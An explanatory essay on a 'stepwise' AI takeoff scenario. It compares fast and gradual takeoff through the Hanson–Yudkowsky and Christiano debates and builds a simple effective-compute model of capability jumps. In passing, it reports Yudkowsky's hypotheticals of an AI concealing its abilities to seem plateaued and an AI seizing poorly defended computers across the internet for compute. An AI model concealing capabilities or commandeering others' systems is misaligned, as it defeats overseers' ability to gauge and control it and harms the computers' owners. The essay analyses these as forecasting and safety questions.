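# Slow AI Takeoff in Steps ("Slow-FOOM"): Capability Jumps from Changes of Architecture

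## What is a slow takeoff in steps?

A slow takeoff in steps, or "slow-FOOM", is a scenario in which artificial intelligence takes years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with much of the gain coming in separate jumps. Each jump follows the discovery of a new way to build or train AI systems. Between jumps, capability still grows, but more slowly. Two better-known scenarios are more extreme in opposite directions, with AI either leaping past people within days or improving past them along a smooth curve. The difference matters mainly for safety, because it affects how much warning people get and how often they can try out a safety method on a weaker system before a stronger one exists.

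### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly what people can do across all fields. Researchers define the threshold differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), sets it at systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Expert surveys often ask when machines will outperform people at every task, which is a stricter threshold, or when labour will be fully automated, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation. Both dates are late compared with prediction markets, which by early 2026 pointed to the 2030s, but the 69-year gap suggests how much forecasts depend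 on the wording of the question.

Superintelligence comes later. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), informally describes it as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. A machine that only outperformed the best individual scientist would not qualify.

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines takeoff as the period from some threshold, usually human-level ability, to a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, instead measures it from when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's tasks to when it could do 100%, because he thinks the larger disagreement concerns AI that is still below human level but already hugely important. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, by the writer Scott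 Alexander, summarises the report's forecast as about three years to get from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. The same forecast therefore describes a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's definition and less than one year by the usual definition.

FOOM is slang for a very rapid takeoff in which AI drives its own improvement, but people use it loosely. On LessWrong it can mean any takeoff, while CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, treats it as a synonym for fast takeoff. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses it for a very rapid takeoff whether or not AI improves itself.

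People usually picture takeoff happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term only for the end point of that process, when a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI but had not reached that point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of one cycle the "generation time".

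An architecture is the design of an AI system. The most familiar example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and many of today's language models use. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time. For each word, a transformer computes how much weight to give the other words. During training it does this for a whole passage at once, which suits the parallel chips in data centres. Engineers often use "architecture" only for this kind of internal structure, but the idea of a takeoff in steps requires a broader definition that includes how the system learns. Under that definition, a new training method counts as a change of architecture even if the internal structure stays the same, while a larger version of the same model trained with more data and chips does not.

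Some changes of architecture are much larger than others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) tentatively counts three major paradigms in the history of AI: knowledge engineering, where experts write down rules by hand; deep search, where a program looks many moves ahead; and deep learning, where large neural networks learn from data. It allows for perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, including the transformer. Martin and Eth acknowledge that they have no settled definition of a fundamental breakthrough, which weakens any argument that depends on counting them. A useful working test is to call a change a paradigm shift if trends that fitted the old design stop applying to the new one.

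The last basic term is effective compute, which is computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the calculation, every data centre can do the work of three. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold gain each year, though they warn that every factor is uncertain.

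Effective compute gives a rough measure of a jump's size. If effective compute normally grows tenfold each year, a new architecture that does the same work with a hundredth of the computing power delivers two years of ordinary progress at once. Such a jump above the earlier trend is called a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of ordinary progress it equals. This measure doesn't work if the new architecture can do things the old one couldn't do with any amount of computing power. A jump may be larger if there is an overhang, meaning existing resources, such as data centres, that a new method can use immediately.

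### How long, and how smooth

Most discussions of "fast" and "slow" takeoff conflate how long takeoff lasts with whether capability rises smoothly during it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. On this scale, a five-year takeoff is moderate whether capability rises smoothly or in steps.

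Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in a 2018 essay. As Scott Alexander reports it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year doubling. The four-year doubling must finish first because otherwise any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass the test, since it would also have at least doubled over the four years containing that year.

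"Slow" in Christiano's sense is still extremely fast by historical standards. At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never reached, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano compares a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, a comparison CeSIA repeats. If the Industrial Revolution took about 150 years, a slow takeoff would take between about 18 months and 15 years.

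A takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if the world visibly speeds up before growth explodes. An economy that doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one passes as slow, although the last three doublings together take only seven years. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complained that this usage had people arguing past each other for years, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon suspected that a smooth takeoff would on average be shorter in calendar time, because AI would help with AI research from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody would seriously apply AI to that research until near the end.

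Davidson came to a compatible view in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is dangerously steep to ski. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* records that, partly for such reasons, people in the debate began to speak of continuous and discontinuous progress rather than slow and fast takeoff.

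Whether progress looks smooth depends on the trend it is compared with and on the scale of the chart. Martin and Eth define a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump, with improvement much faster than the previous trend would have suggested. It need not be a break in the mathematical sense. CeSIA more simply treats continuity as a measure of surprise, which depends on the observer. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, as *Modelling Continuous Progress* points out, yet on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems to come out of nowhere. Similarly, a takeoff in steps looks like a staircase on a monthly chart but might look like a steep ramp on a chart of the whole century. The monthly chart is the relevant one for anyone who has to act between steps.

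Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | Smooth curve | Much of the gain in jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Days to months** | A feedback loop that accelerates very steeply but without a break | A sudden leap past human level, the classic FOOM |
| **Years** | The usual picture of gradual takeoff | Stepwise takeoff |

CeSIA's textbook calls the bottom right cell a "slow discontinuous takeoff" and illustrates it with a curve that keeps rising and occasionally jumps. CeSIA credits the drawing to Martin and Eth, whose four-way chart sorts scenarios by whether AI research explosively accelerates itself and whether there is a jump around the human level. Their chart includes only one jump, while a stepwise takeoff has several, some of them after AI has passed human ability.

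Christiano's test could class a stepwise takeoff as either slow or fast, because the test measures world output and the steps are in capability. Davidson separates the two, since capability can rise quickly while its effect on the economy is delayed until businesses adopt it. If adoption spreads the effect of each step over several years, output might well double in four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow. If one step is so large, and adoption so quick, that output goes straight from ordinary growth to doubling within a year, the takeoff counts as fast, even if it continues for another decade.

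### Three claims

Stepwise takeoff comes down to three claims about new architectures.

1. They bring large gains. Much of the road from human-level AI to superintelligence comes from changes of design, and not only from more chips, more data and small refinements. If this is false, the curve is smooth and takeoff is gradual.
2. They arrive one at a time. If several land together, or if each discovery hands researchers the next one within days, the separate steps merge into a single leap.
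3. There is usable time between them. The interval between two steps has to be long enough for people to study the new system and change what they do because of it.

"Usable" is the vaguest word in the list. Six months might be long enough to test a model but far too short to pass a law. Engineers also keep enlarging and refining the current design during an interval, so the system people face at the end is stronger than the one they began to study.

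The first two claims are in some tension. Martin and Eth make the simplifying assumption that the breakthroughs still needed for human-level AI are all roughly the same size, so the more there are, the less each one adds. In their "few" case, AI needs at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, and the last one might take AI from well below human level to human level. In their "intermediate" case, AI needs three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs, and the last one is only an increment. A stepwise takeoff requires a number in between, with enough breakthroughs to form a series but few enough that each has a noticeable effect. Unequal sizes would ease the tension, since a handful of large steps could stand out among many small ones. Their count also stops at human level, so it doesn't cover any large changes of design that might come later.

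A slow takeoff in steps is possible even if AI contributes to AI research. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence (more scale, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement) and expect that several may run in parallel. New paradigms could produce the steps even if AI systems did much of the work of finding them. The third claim would then be the most vulnerable, because researchers who work faster may also find the next architecture sooner. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that it may be better to picture a series of transformative changes in society than a single change when AGI arrives. This resembles the stepwise picture, but they attribute the series to AI-enabled breakthroughs across science and technology, not only to new AI designs.

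### Where the label comes from

The word FOOM became attached to AI through a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to improve itself explosively, and the economist Robin Hanson, who did not. The term "Slow-FOOM" has no canonical source or agreed definition.

The closest phrase to "Slow-FOOM" is "relatively-slow-foom", which appears in the comments on Jacob Cannell's post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Cannell uses Foom to mean an AI going from the capability of one person to that of human civilisation within days or hours, which he argues is possible but unlikely. One reader replied with a more gradual scenario, in which a leading company builds an AI researcher as good as its own technical staff, runs many copies of it, and has mixed teams of people and AIs work on the next generation.

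A second reader called this "relatively-slow-foom" and estimated its speed. The first few generations would take a few months each, and each would improve on the last by less than a factor of two. The total gain would be about a hundredfold, give or take a factor of ten, over six to twelve months. This reader wanted to replace stories in which the gain is ten-thousandfold or more in the first few days. At less than a doubling per generation, a hundredfold gain takes at least seven generations, which fit into a year only if they average under two months each. Later generations would therefore have to come faster than the first few or improve by more.

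That scenario differs from a stepwise takeoff in both its duration and the source of its growth. It lasts a year at most, and its growth comes from many small improvements that compound, usually without a change of architecture. The commenters in the thread saw radical new algorithms as a hazard. They thought an unexpected discovery might turn a slowish foom into a really fast one, and that the people and AIs involved should agree to stop and think before using it. A stepwise takeoff consists entirely of such discoveries, and the hope is that each one leaves time to stop and think before the next.

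## How does it differ from fast and gradual takeoff?

Stepwise takeoff shares the idea behind fast takeoff that a better design can bring a large and sudden gain. It combines this with the idea behind gradual takeoff that the process lasts years and AI changes the world well before it reaches its most dangerous level. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued about both ideas at length, first with Robin Hanson and later with Paul Christiano.

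### How lumpy is innovation?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts, most from late 2008, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson accepted that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world.

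In his best-known argument, from *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares an AI that improves itself to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. Without reinvestment, the total interest grows linearly, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. With reinvestment, growth at any moment is proportional to what is already there, dy/dt = my, so the sum grows exponentially. He thought a feedback loop of this kind in AI research would almost always either fizzle out, because each improvement led to too few others, or explode. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow target he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

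One reader objected that the equation has no "keyhole", because m can take any value. Ability doubles about every seven years if m is 0.1 a year, and every 25 days if m is 10. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff without making quantitative predictions. He answered that the speeds people would experience as gradual are a small part of the range. His answer would be good if nobody knew anything about m, but one comment on the post pointed out that humans do all the early work on AI, so the process at least starts at a human pace.

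Stepwise takeoff doesn't have to follow the precise pattern of diminishing returns that Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff would need. Each design can stop improving, as he thought would happen with many feedback loops, and then a new design can start another burst.

*Hard Takeoff* describes other routes to a sudden gain. Human brains are anatomically similar to chimpanzee brains but achieve vastly more. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that a nearly complete mind might become far more powerful once it gets its last "gear". Another route is an overhang in processor speed. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so whoever worked out how to make computers think might abruptly speed up thought. Finally, he expected a jump when AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. In each case,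 understanding how to design a mind matters more than having a large stock of knowledge.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson saw the heart of the dispute as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. The scenario he argued against is a takeoff in steps with almost no time between them. A team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI finds the next insight sooner than all the rival teams combined, restructures itself, and repeats this until, a few weeks later, it knows more than the rest of the world.

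Hanson thought such insights were rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that more widely useful innovations are rarer. An insight that improved nearly all mental work would be about as widely useful as an innovation can be. He added that older AI researchers tend to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He thought humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let them accumulate culture, which doesn't require a much better brain design.

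Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, and used its own tools to make better ones. In his collection with Yudkowsky, Hanson says Engelbart had the key insights decades early, but his team never became radically productive. Hanson thought this was because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

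Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when a few discoveries provide much of the gain. If AI research is lumpy, whoever makes one of these big discoveries leaps ahead of rivals who would otherwise stay close. In *How Different AGI Software*, written after the Go program AlphaGo had revived the argument, Hanson granted that one innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but maintained that big lumps are rare. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told the research group AI Impacts that seeing big, lumpy innovations greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind.

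The disagreement is therefore about the distribution of lump sizes, and stepwise takeoff is the middle case. It needs some lumps large enough to stand out from ordinary progress, but none large enough to carry AI all the way to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's account of human evolution is closer to this than his talk of a last gear suggests. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guessed that a cascade of improvements, each leading to the next, had pushed humans ahead of chimpanzees.

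Later AI systems haven't settled the matter. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored both men's predictions and gave Hanson a slight edge, partly because modern deep learning began roughly by running old methods on far more hardware. But Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, and today's language models learn from data instead. Readers of the assessment disagreed about how many separate advances went into even a single system. One saw GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as a hundred small improvements on its predecessor. Another thought the main difference was more computing power, plus the engineering needed to use it. If the second reader is right, GPT-4 involved hardly any new insight, large or small, and would be poor evidence for either man.

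### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero had one network, was given only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human.

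Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge of this kind and the need to buy specialised components from many other companies were supposed to prevent rapid gains. Yet DeepMind was far ahead with a simpler system. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky concluded that better architecture alone could produce something that looked like FOOM.

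Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple tools. Programmers have had superhuman methods for sorting lists for decades, and statisticians have linear regression, which beats human judgement at many kinds of prediction. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool. He argued that doing most of the work in an economy requires combining many tools in complicated ways, and that in those combinations the architecture matters less than the mass of detail. Finding one more tool is therefore weak evidence about whether some final tool would let its owner overtake the world.

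Some readers thought this was too dismissive, since earlier Go programs were also complicated combinations and the new architecture made much of that complication unnecessary. I think they had a point about Go, but Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games, and most work has none of these.

What happened after AlphaGo Zero is more informative about stepwise takeoff. Its new design brought a very large gain, but being superhuman at Go didn't help the program find its own successor. DeepMind's researchers still had to do that work, and they extended the approach beyond board games, for instance to Atari video games with a later program called MuZero. This looks more like a step than a FOOM, although the step was in a narrow range of skills.

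### The slightly worse version

Christiano argued for gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay. He claimed that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this weaker AI will already transform the world. The weaker AI should come first if many people are working on the problem and it is nearly as useful as the stronger one.

This argument relies heavily on competition for profit. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much, trained an AI that transformed the world but couldn't take it over, and earned the profits in the meantime.

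In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it does research about as fast as they do, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its capability in ten seconds rather than a year. He thought that AI would take around a year to become twice as useful when it overtook them, and that later doublings would come sooner, with doubling times of 12, 6 and then 3 months. If the times kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years without a discontinuity in capability.

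Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would exist but argued that a precursor could have most of the technology and almost none of the impact. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one, at the University of Chicago, by only about an hour. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", by his estimate, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

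Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee argument was that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so small changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should pick up such changes early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it finally set one up, but few real companies would make that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small design change can bring very wide abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

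They also disagreed about whether heavy investment would make sudden jumps less likely. Christiano thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected no such easy wins once companies had invested trillions of dollars in AI. Yudkowsky thought investors could put that money into the field and still miss the design that mattered, which might be a "weird prototype" outside the main line of work. The Wright brothers, for example, spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport.

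Stepwise takeoff can happen only if Yudkowsky is right that large gains from new designs stay undiscovered even while companies spend heavily on looking for them, and Christiano is right that weaker systems matter before stronger ones arrive. Neither man was certain of his view. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

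### Smooth causes and sudden effects

Part of the argument made no progress because one side talked about continuous change and the other about discrete events, and a single process can have both. For example, water heated in a pan gets hotter until it reaches boiling point. Then its temperature stops rising and the heat turns it into steam. The water's behaviour changes abruptly even though the heat is supplied steadily.

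Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold at a factor of 0.999 and rises by about as much at 1.001, so a 0.2% difference determines whether the reaction dies out or grows exponentially. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions how well this fits AI, because discoveries, unlike neutrons, mostly don't disappear. An AI that keeps finding improvements might progress slowly, but its capabilities wouldn't shrink.

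A simple equation shows how AI could take over its own development without any such threshold:

dA/dt = h + rA

Here A is the ability of AI, h is the progress that human researchers make each year, and rA is the progress that AI adds. At first h dominates and ability rises in nearly a straight line, but as A grows, rA comes to dominate and growth becomes exponential. When the two contributions are equal, progress is only twice as fast as with humans alone, which is the kind of handover Christiano had in mind. The equation produces a step only if something in it changes suddenly, for instance if a new architecture raises r.

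Sudden effects can also come from the choice of what to measure. Researchers used to track language models by how well they predicted a standard collection of text, and on that measure GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, mostly continued an existing trend. But as the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out in a comment that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses, the trend couldn't be used to predict which abilities would appear at which score. A model could improve by the same small amount every year but go from useless to useful in just one of those years. An ability that appears this way isn't a step in the sense used here, because it comes from enlarging an existing design rather than changing the architecture.

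Gwern also described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if another method arrives in time. This description fits both gradual and stepwise takeoff, because many small, overlapping curves add up to a smooth rise, while a few large ones with gaps between them produce a series of steps.

### The three pictures side by side

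The entries for fast and gradual takeoff below mostly follow Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions. Those for stepwise takeoff follow from its definition.

| | Fast | Gradual | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Days to months | Usually years, but less if the curve is steep | Years |
| **Shape** | One leap | A smooth, usually accelerating curve | Several jumps, with slower growth between them |
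| **Warning before the dangerous level** | Little or none | Years of visibly growing effects | Years of general warning, but perhaps little before the step that reaches it |
| **Front-runner's likely lead** | Enough to control what happens next | Small, because rivals have similar systems | Large just after a step, then shrinking as rivals copy the design |
| **How far safety lessons carry forward** | Hardly at all, so the theory must be ready beforehand | Mostly, because each system resembles the last | Well within one design, less reliably to the next |
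| **One year before AGI** | The economy is near its usual trend, and many people expect a long wait | AI is already speeding up research and growth | AI is already valuable, but AGI may depend on a design nobody has built yet |

Of the features compared here, the front-runner's lead is the least certain for stepwise takeoff. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Hanson says the gap between competitors widens when progress comes in a few large advances, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share technical standards. A new architecture is a large advance, but it may also be a simple idea that rivals can copy from a published paper or learn from a departing employee. The lead could therefore last years or only weeks, depending on how well a company keeps its secret and whether rivals already have the chips to use it.

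The last row matters most to forecasters. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that the fast and gradual pictures look much the same until the end, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until shortly before disaster. That made it hard for him and Christiano to find anything to bet on. Stepwise takeoff is easier to test early because it predicts several jumps, some of which should come before the dangerous one.

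### Which observations would tell them apart?

The most useful observation for distinguishing stepwise from gradual takeoff would be a jump across many tasks that follows a change of architecture in a field where companies were already spending heavily. Each condition rules out another explanation. A jump on only one task might be a quirk of the test, and a jump without a new architecture might come from the old one crossing a threshold. If spending rose sharply at the same time, as Christiano thought it had for AlphaGo, the money might explain the gain.

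It would also help to know how good a new architecture is when it first appears. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how a new competitor might overtake an established one, Christiano bet that people would usually adopt the newcomer while it was still slightly worse than its predecessor. In that case, overall progress speeds up when the newcomer overtakes its predecessor, but it doesn't jump. Under stepwise takeoff, at least some new architectures would be far ahead of the old ones by the time anyone puts serious resources into them, or within weeks of that.

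Revenue is a weaker test, because it can rise smoothly even when capability jumps. Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on whether revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would rise smoothly or in jumps. Christiano noted that programmers might adopt the tool slowly enough to hide jumps in what it could do. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep revenue well below the product's value.

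A fast takeoff with interruptions is harder to distinguish from a stepwise one, because progress stalls and then jumps in both. An AI that can improve itself very quickly might still have to wait for chips, electricity or a regulator's permission, and its progress would jump whenever the obstacle was removed. In that case, more resources or fewer restrictions are enough to restart rapid growth with the same architecture, whereas in a stepwise takeoff they bring only moderate gains and the next jump requires a new idea.

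*Hard Takeoff* gives an example of the interrupted kind. Yudkowsky imagines an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra computing power alone could be enough to set off runaway growth. Before that, an observer might have thought the architecture had reached its limit. A laboratory could check for this by giving an apparently stalled system ten times the computing power in a controlled setting and measuring whether its rate of improvement rises briefly or keeps rising. The test would be risky if the rate kept rising.

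Delays that people impose can have a similar effect. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. The unused ability would build up during the delay and take effect all at once. An observer would need to know what the existing systems could already have done, if allowed, to tell this apart from a step.

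That knowledge may be hard to get if the AI has reasons to hide its abilities. Yudkowsky argued that a system that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would take no forbidden action, because people might still catch it, but one that could conceal everything might act at once. From outside, the first system would seem to have plateaued. Capability tests can distinguish a real plateau from a false one only if the system tries to do well on them.

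## How is a stepwise model built?

A stepwise model can be built in stages, starting from smooth growth in effective compute. Later stages move part of that growth into jumps, make their timing random, and then let AI speed up the search for the next jump. The growth rates in the first stage come from published estimates. Nobody has comparable estimates of how often jumps arrive or what share of progress they account for, so the examples below use illustrative values of four years between jumps and two-thirds of progress.

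### The smooth baseline

The baseline multiplies together the yearly growth factors that Genewein and colleagues estimate for computing power per dollar, spending on hardware and the efficiency of algorithms, in that order. If effective compute is E₀ today, then after t years it is

E(t) = E₀ × (1.5 × 2.5 × 3)^t = E₀ × 11.25^t

Effective compute grows by about 1.05 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Algorithms contribute 0.48 of these, or 45% of the total, and this is the share that a change of architecture affects. The rest comes from chips and spending, which keep growing with or without new ideas.

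All three factors could change. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would double the total to 22.5. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever, and if it stopped growing, the total would drop from 11.25 to 4.5.

Davidson's compute-centric model for Open Philanthropy turns growth rates like these into a length of takeoff. He assumes that a certain amount of effective compute is enough to train AGI, and that a smaller amount is enough to train AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. He calls the difference the "effective FLOP gap", after the floating-point operations in which engineers count computation. Takeoff then lasts for as long as the largest training run takes to cross the gap:

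length of takeoff = size of gap ÷ growth rate

His full *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, and hardware and software each improve at 40%. These rates compound continuously, so they add up to 110%, and effective compute takes about 13 years to grow a millionfold.

Davidson's best guess for the actual gap is four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. At the baseline rate of 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross that gap in 3.8 years. His own simple calculation gives eight years. He expected growth to slow from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, because the largest training run can't keep taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips.

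The more detailed version, the Full Takeoff Model, replaces the fixed growth rates with a small simulated economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and limits how easily one can replace another. The economy's output in one period determines how much capital, compute and automation it has in the next. This creates a feedback loop, because more effective compute lets AI do more of the research, and the research produces more effective compute.

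When Davidson modelled human investment more carefully but left out AI's help with research, takeoff in his best-guess scenario lasted about 12 years. Adding AI's help shortened it to about five. He then ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. AI's contribution to hardware and software research overtakes that of rising human investment only when AI can do roughly a quarter of the cognitive tasks, so most of the acceleration comes late.

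None of this produces steps, because Davidson assumes that AGI comes from improving and enlarging current methods and that capability rises continuously with research effort. His model can represent one kind of jump if the gap is very narrow, since smooth growth in compute would then carry AI across it in months. He allowed for other jumps by adjusting the simulation's results himself. One in ten simulated takeoffs was shorter than 0.8 years, but he personally estimated the 10th percentile at 0.3 years, partly because the model leaves out discontinuities.

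### Steps at the same average pace

Now suppose that a new architecture arrives every G years, and that steps bring a share p of all algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve a-fold a year on average, each step multiplies effective compute by

J = a^(p × G)

and between steps effective compute grows each year by a factor of

g = 1.5 × 2.5 × a^(1 − p)

If algorithms improve threefold a year and two-thirds of that progress, on a log scale, arrives in steps four years apart, each step multiplies effective compute by 3^(8/3), or about 19. Between steps, effective compute grows about 5.4-fold a year. Four years of that growth plus one step multiply effective compute by about 16,000, the same as four years at the baseline of 11.25-fold a year, so the steps change the timing of growth but not its average pace.

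How big this step looks depends on the trend people compare it with. The average pace over several steps is 11.25-fold growth a year, so a 19-fold gain equals 1.2 years of progress (ln 19 ÷ ln 11.25). Someone who fits a trend only to the years since the last step expects 5.4-fold growth a year, and sees 1.7 years of progress arrive at once. Extending that trend also underestimates where AI will be in four years by a factor of 19.

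The table shows how the result changes with the share of progress that comes in steps and the pace of algorithmic progress. The gap is four years in every case.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Share in steps | Size of each step | Growth per year between steps | Step in years of average progress | Step in years at the pace between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | One third | 4.3-fold | 7.8-fold | 0.6 | 0.7 |
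| 3-fold | Two thirds | 19-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | All | 81-fold | 3.75-fold | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 6-fold | Two thirds | 119-fold | 6.8-fold | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | All | 1,296-fold | 3.75-fold | 2.3 | 5.4 |

Moderate steps therefore don't require AI to progress faster on average than it already does. A forecaster can accept every measured growth rate in the baseline and still expect a jump equal to one or two years of progress every four years.

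Algorithms supply 45% of the baseline growth, so a step can be worth at most 45% of the gap before it, or 1.8 years of average progress after a four-year gap. A step worth ten years of average progress would need 22 years of accumulated algorithmic progress. For millionfold steps to arrive every four years, algorithms would have to improve about 32-fold a year on average, more than ten times the baseline factor. Expecting such large steps therefore means believing either that they are very rare or that the average pace is about to rise.

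Steps would stand out more if spending on hardware levelled off, because ordinary progress between them would be slower. With flat spending, effective compute would grow only about 2.2-fold a year between steps, and the same 19-fold step would equal 3.8 years of growth at that pace. If all algorithmic progress also came in steps, growth between them would fall to 1.5-fold a year, and an 81-fold step would equal almost 11 years of growth.

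The model also treats each step as instantaneous, which is unrealistic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers have to adapt a new algorithm to existing hardware and infrastructure, and that some innovations show their full effect only in large training runs. If a 19-fold gain took two years to take full effect, effective compute would grow about 23-fold a year for two years and 5.4-fold a year for the next two. A chart would show alternating fast and slow periods, and people might disagree about whether it contained steps.

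The two-thirds share may well be too high. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the measured efficiency gains to many small changes that add up, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes large jumps as rare in fields where people are already working hard on improvements. If the share is one third, a step is worth about seven months of average progress, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual unevenness of new releases.

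### Steps at random times

Discoveries don't keep to a schedule. The simplest way to make their timing random is to give a step the same chance of arriving on any day, however long people have already waited. If the average gap is four years, the chance of seeing no step for T years is

P(no step in T years) = e^(−T/4)

If steps come every four years on average, the chance of seeing none is 61% over two years, 37% over four and 14% over eight. Two years without a step would therefore be only weak evidence against the model. Someone who began with equal odds on this model and on "no steps at all" would still give this model about 38% after two years without a step, and 12% after eight.

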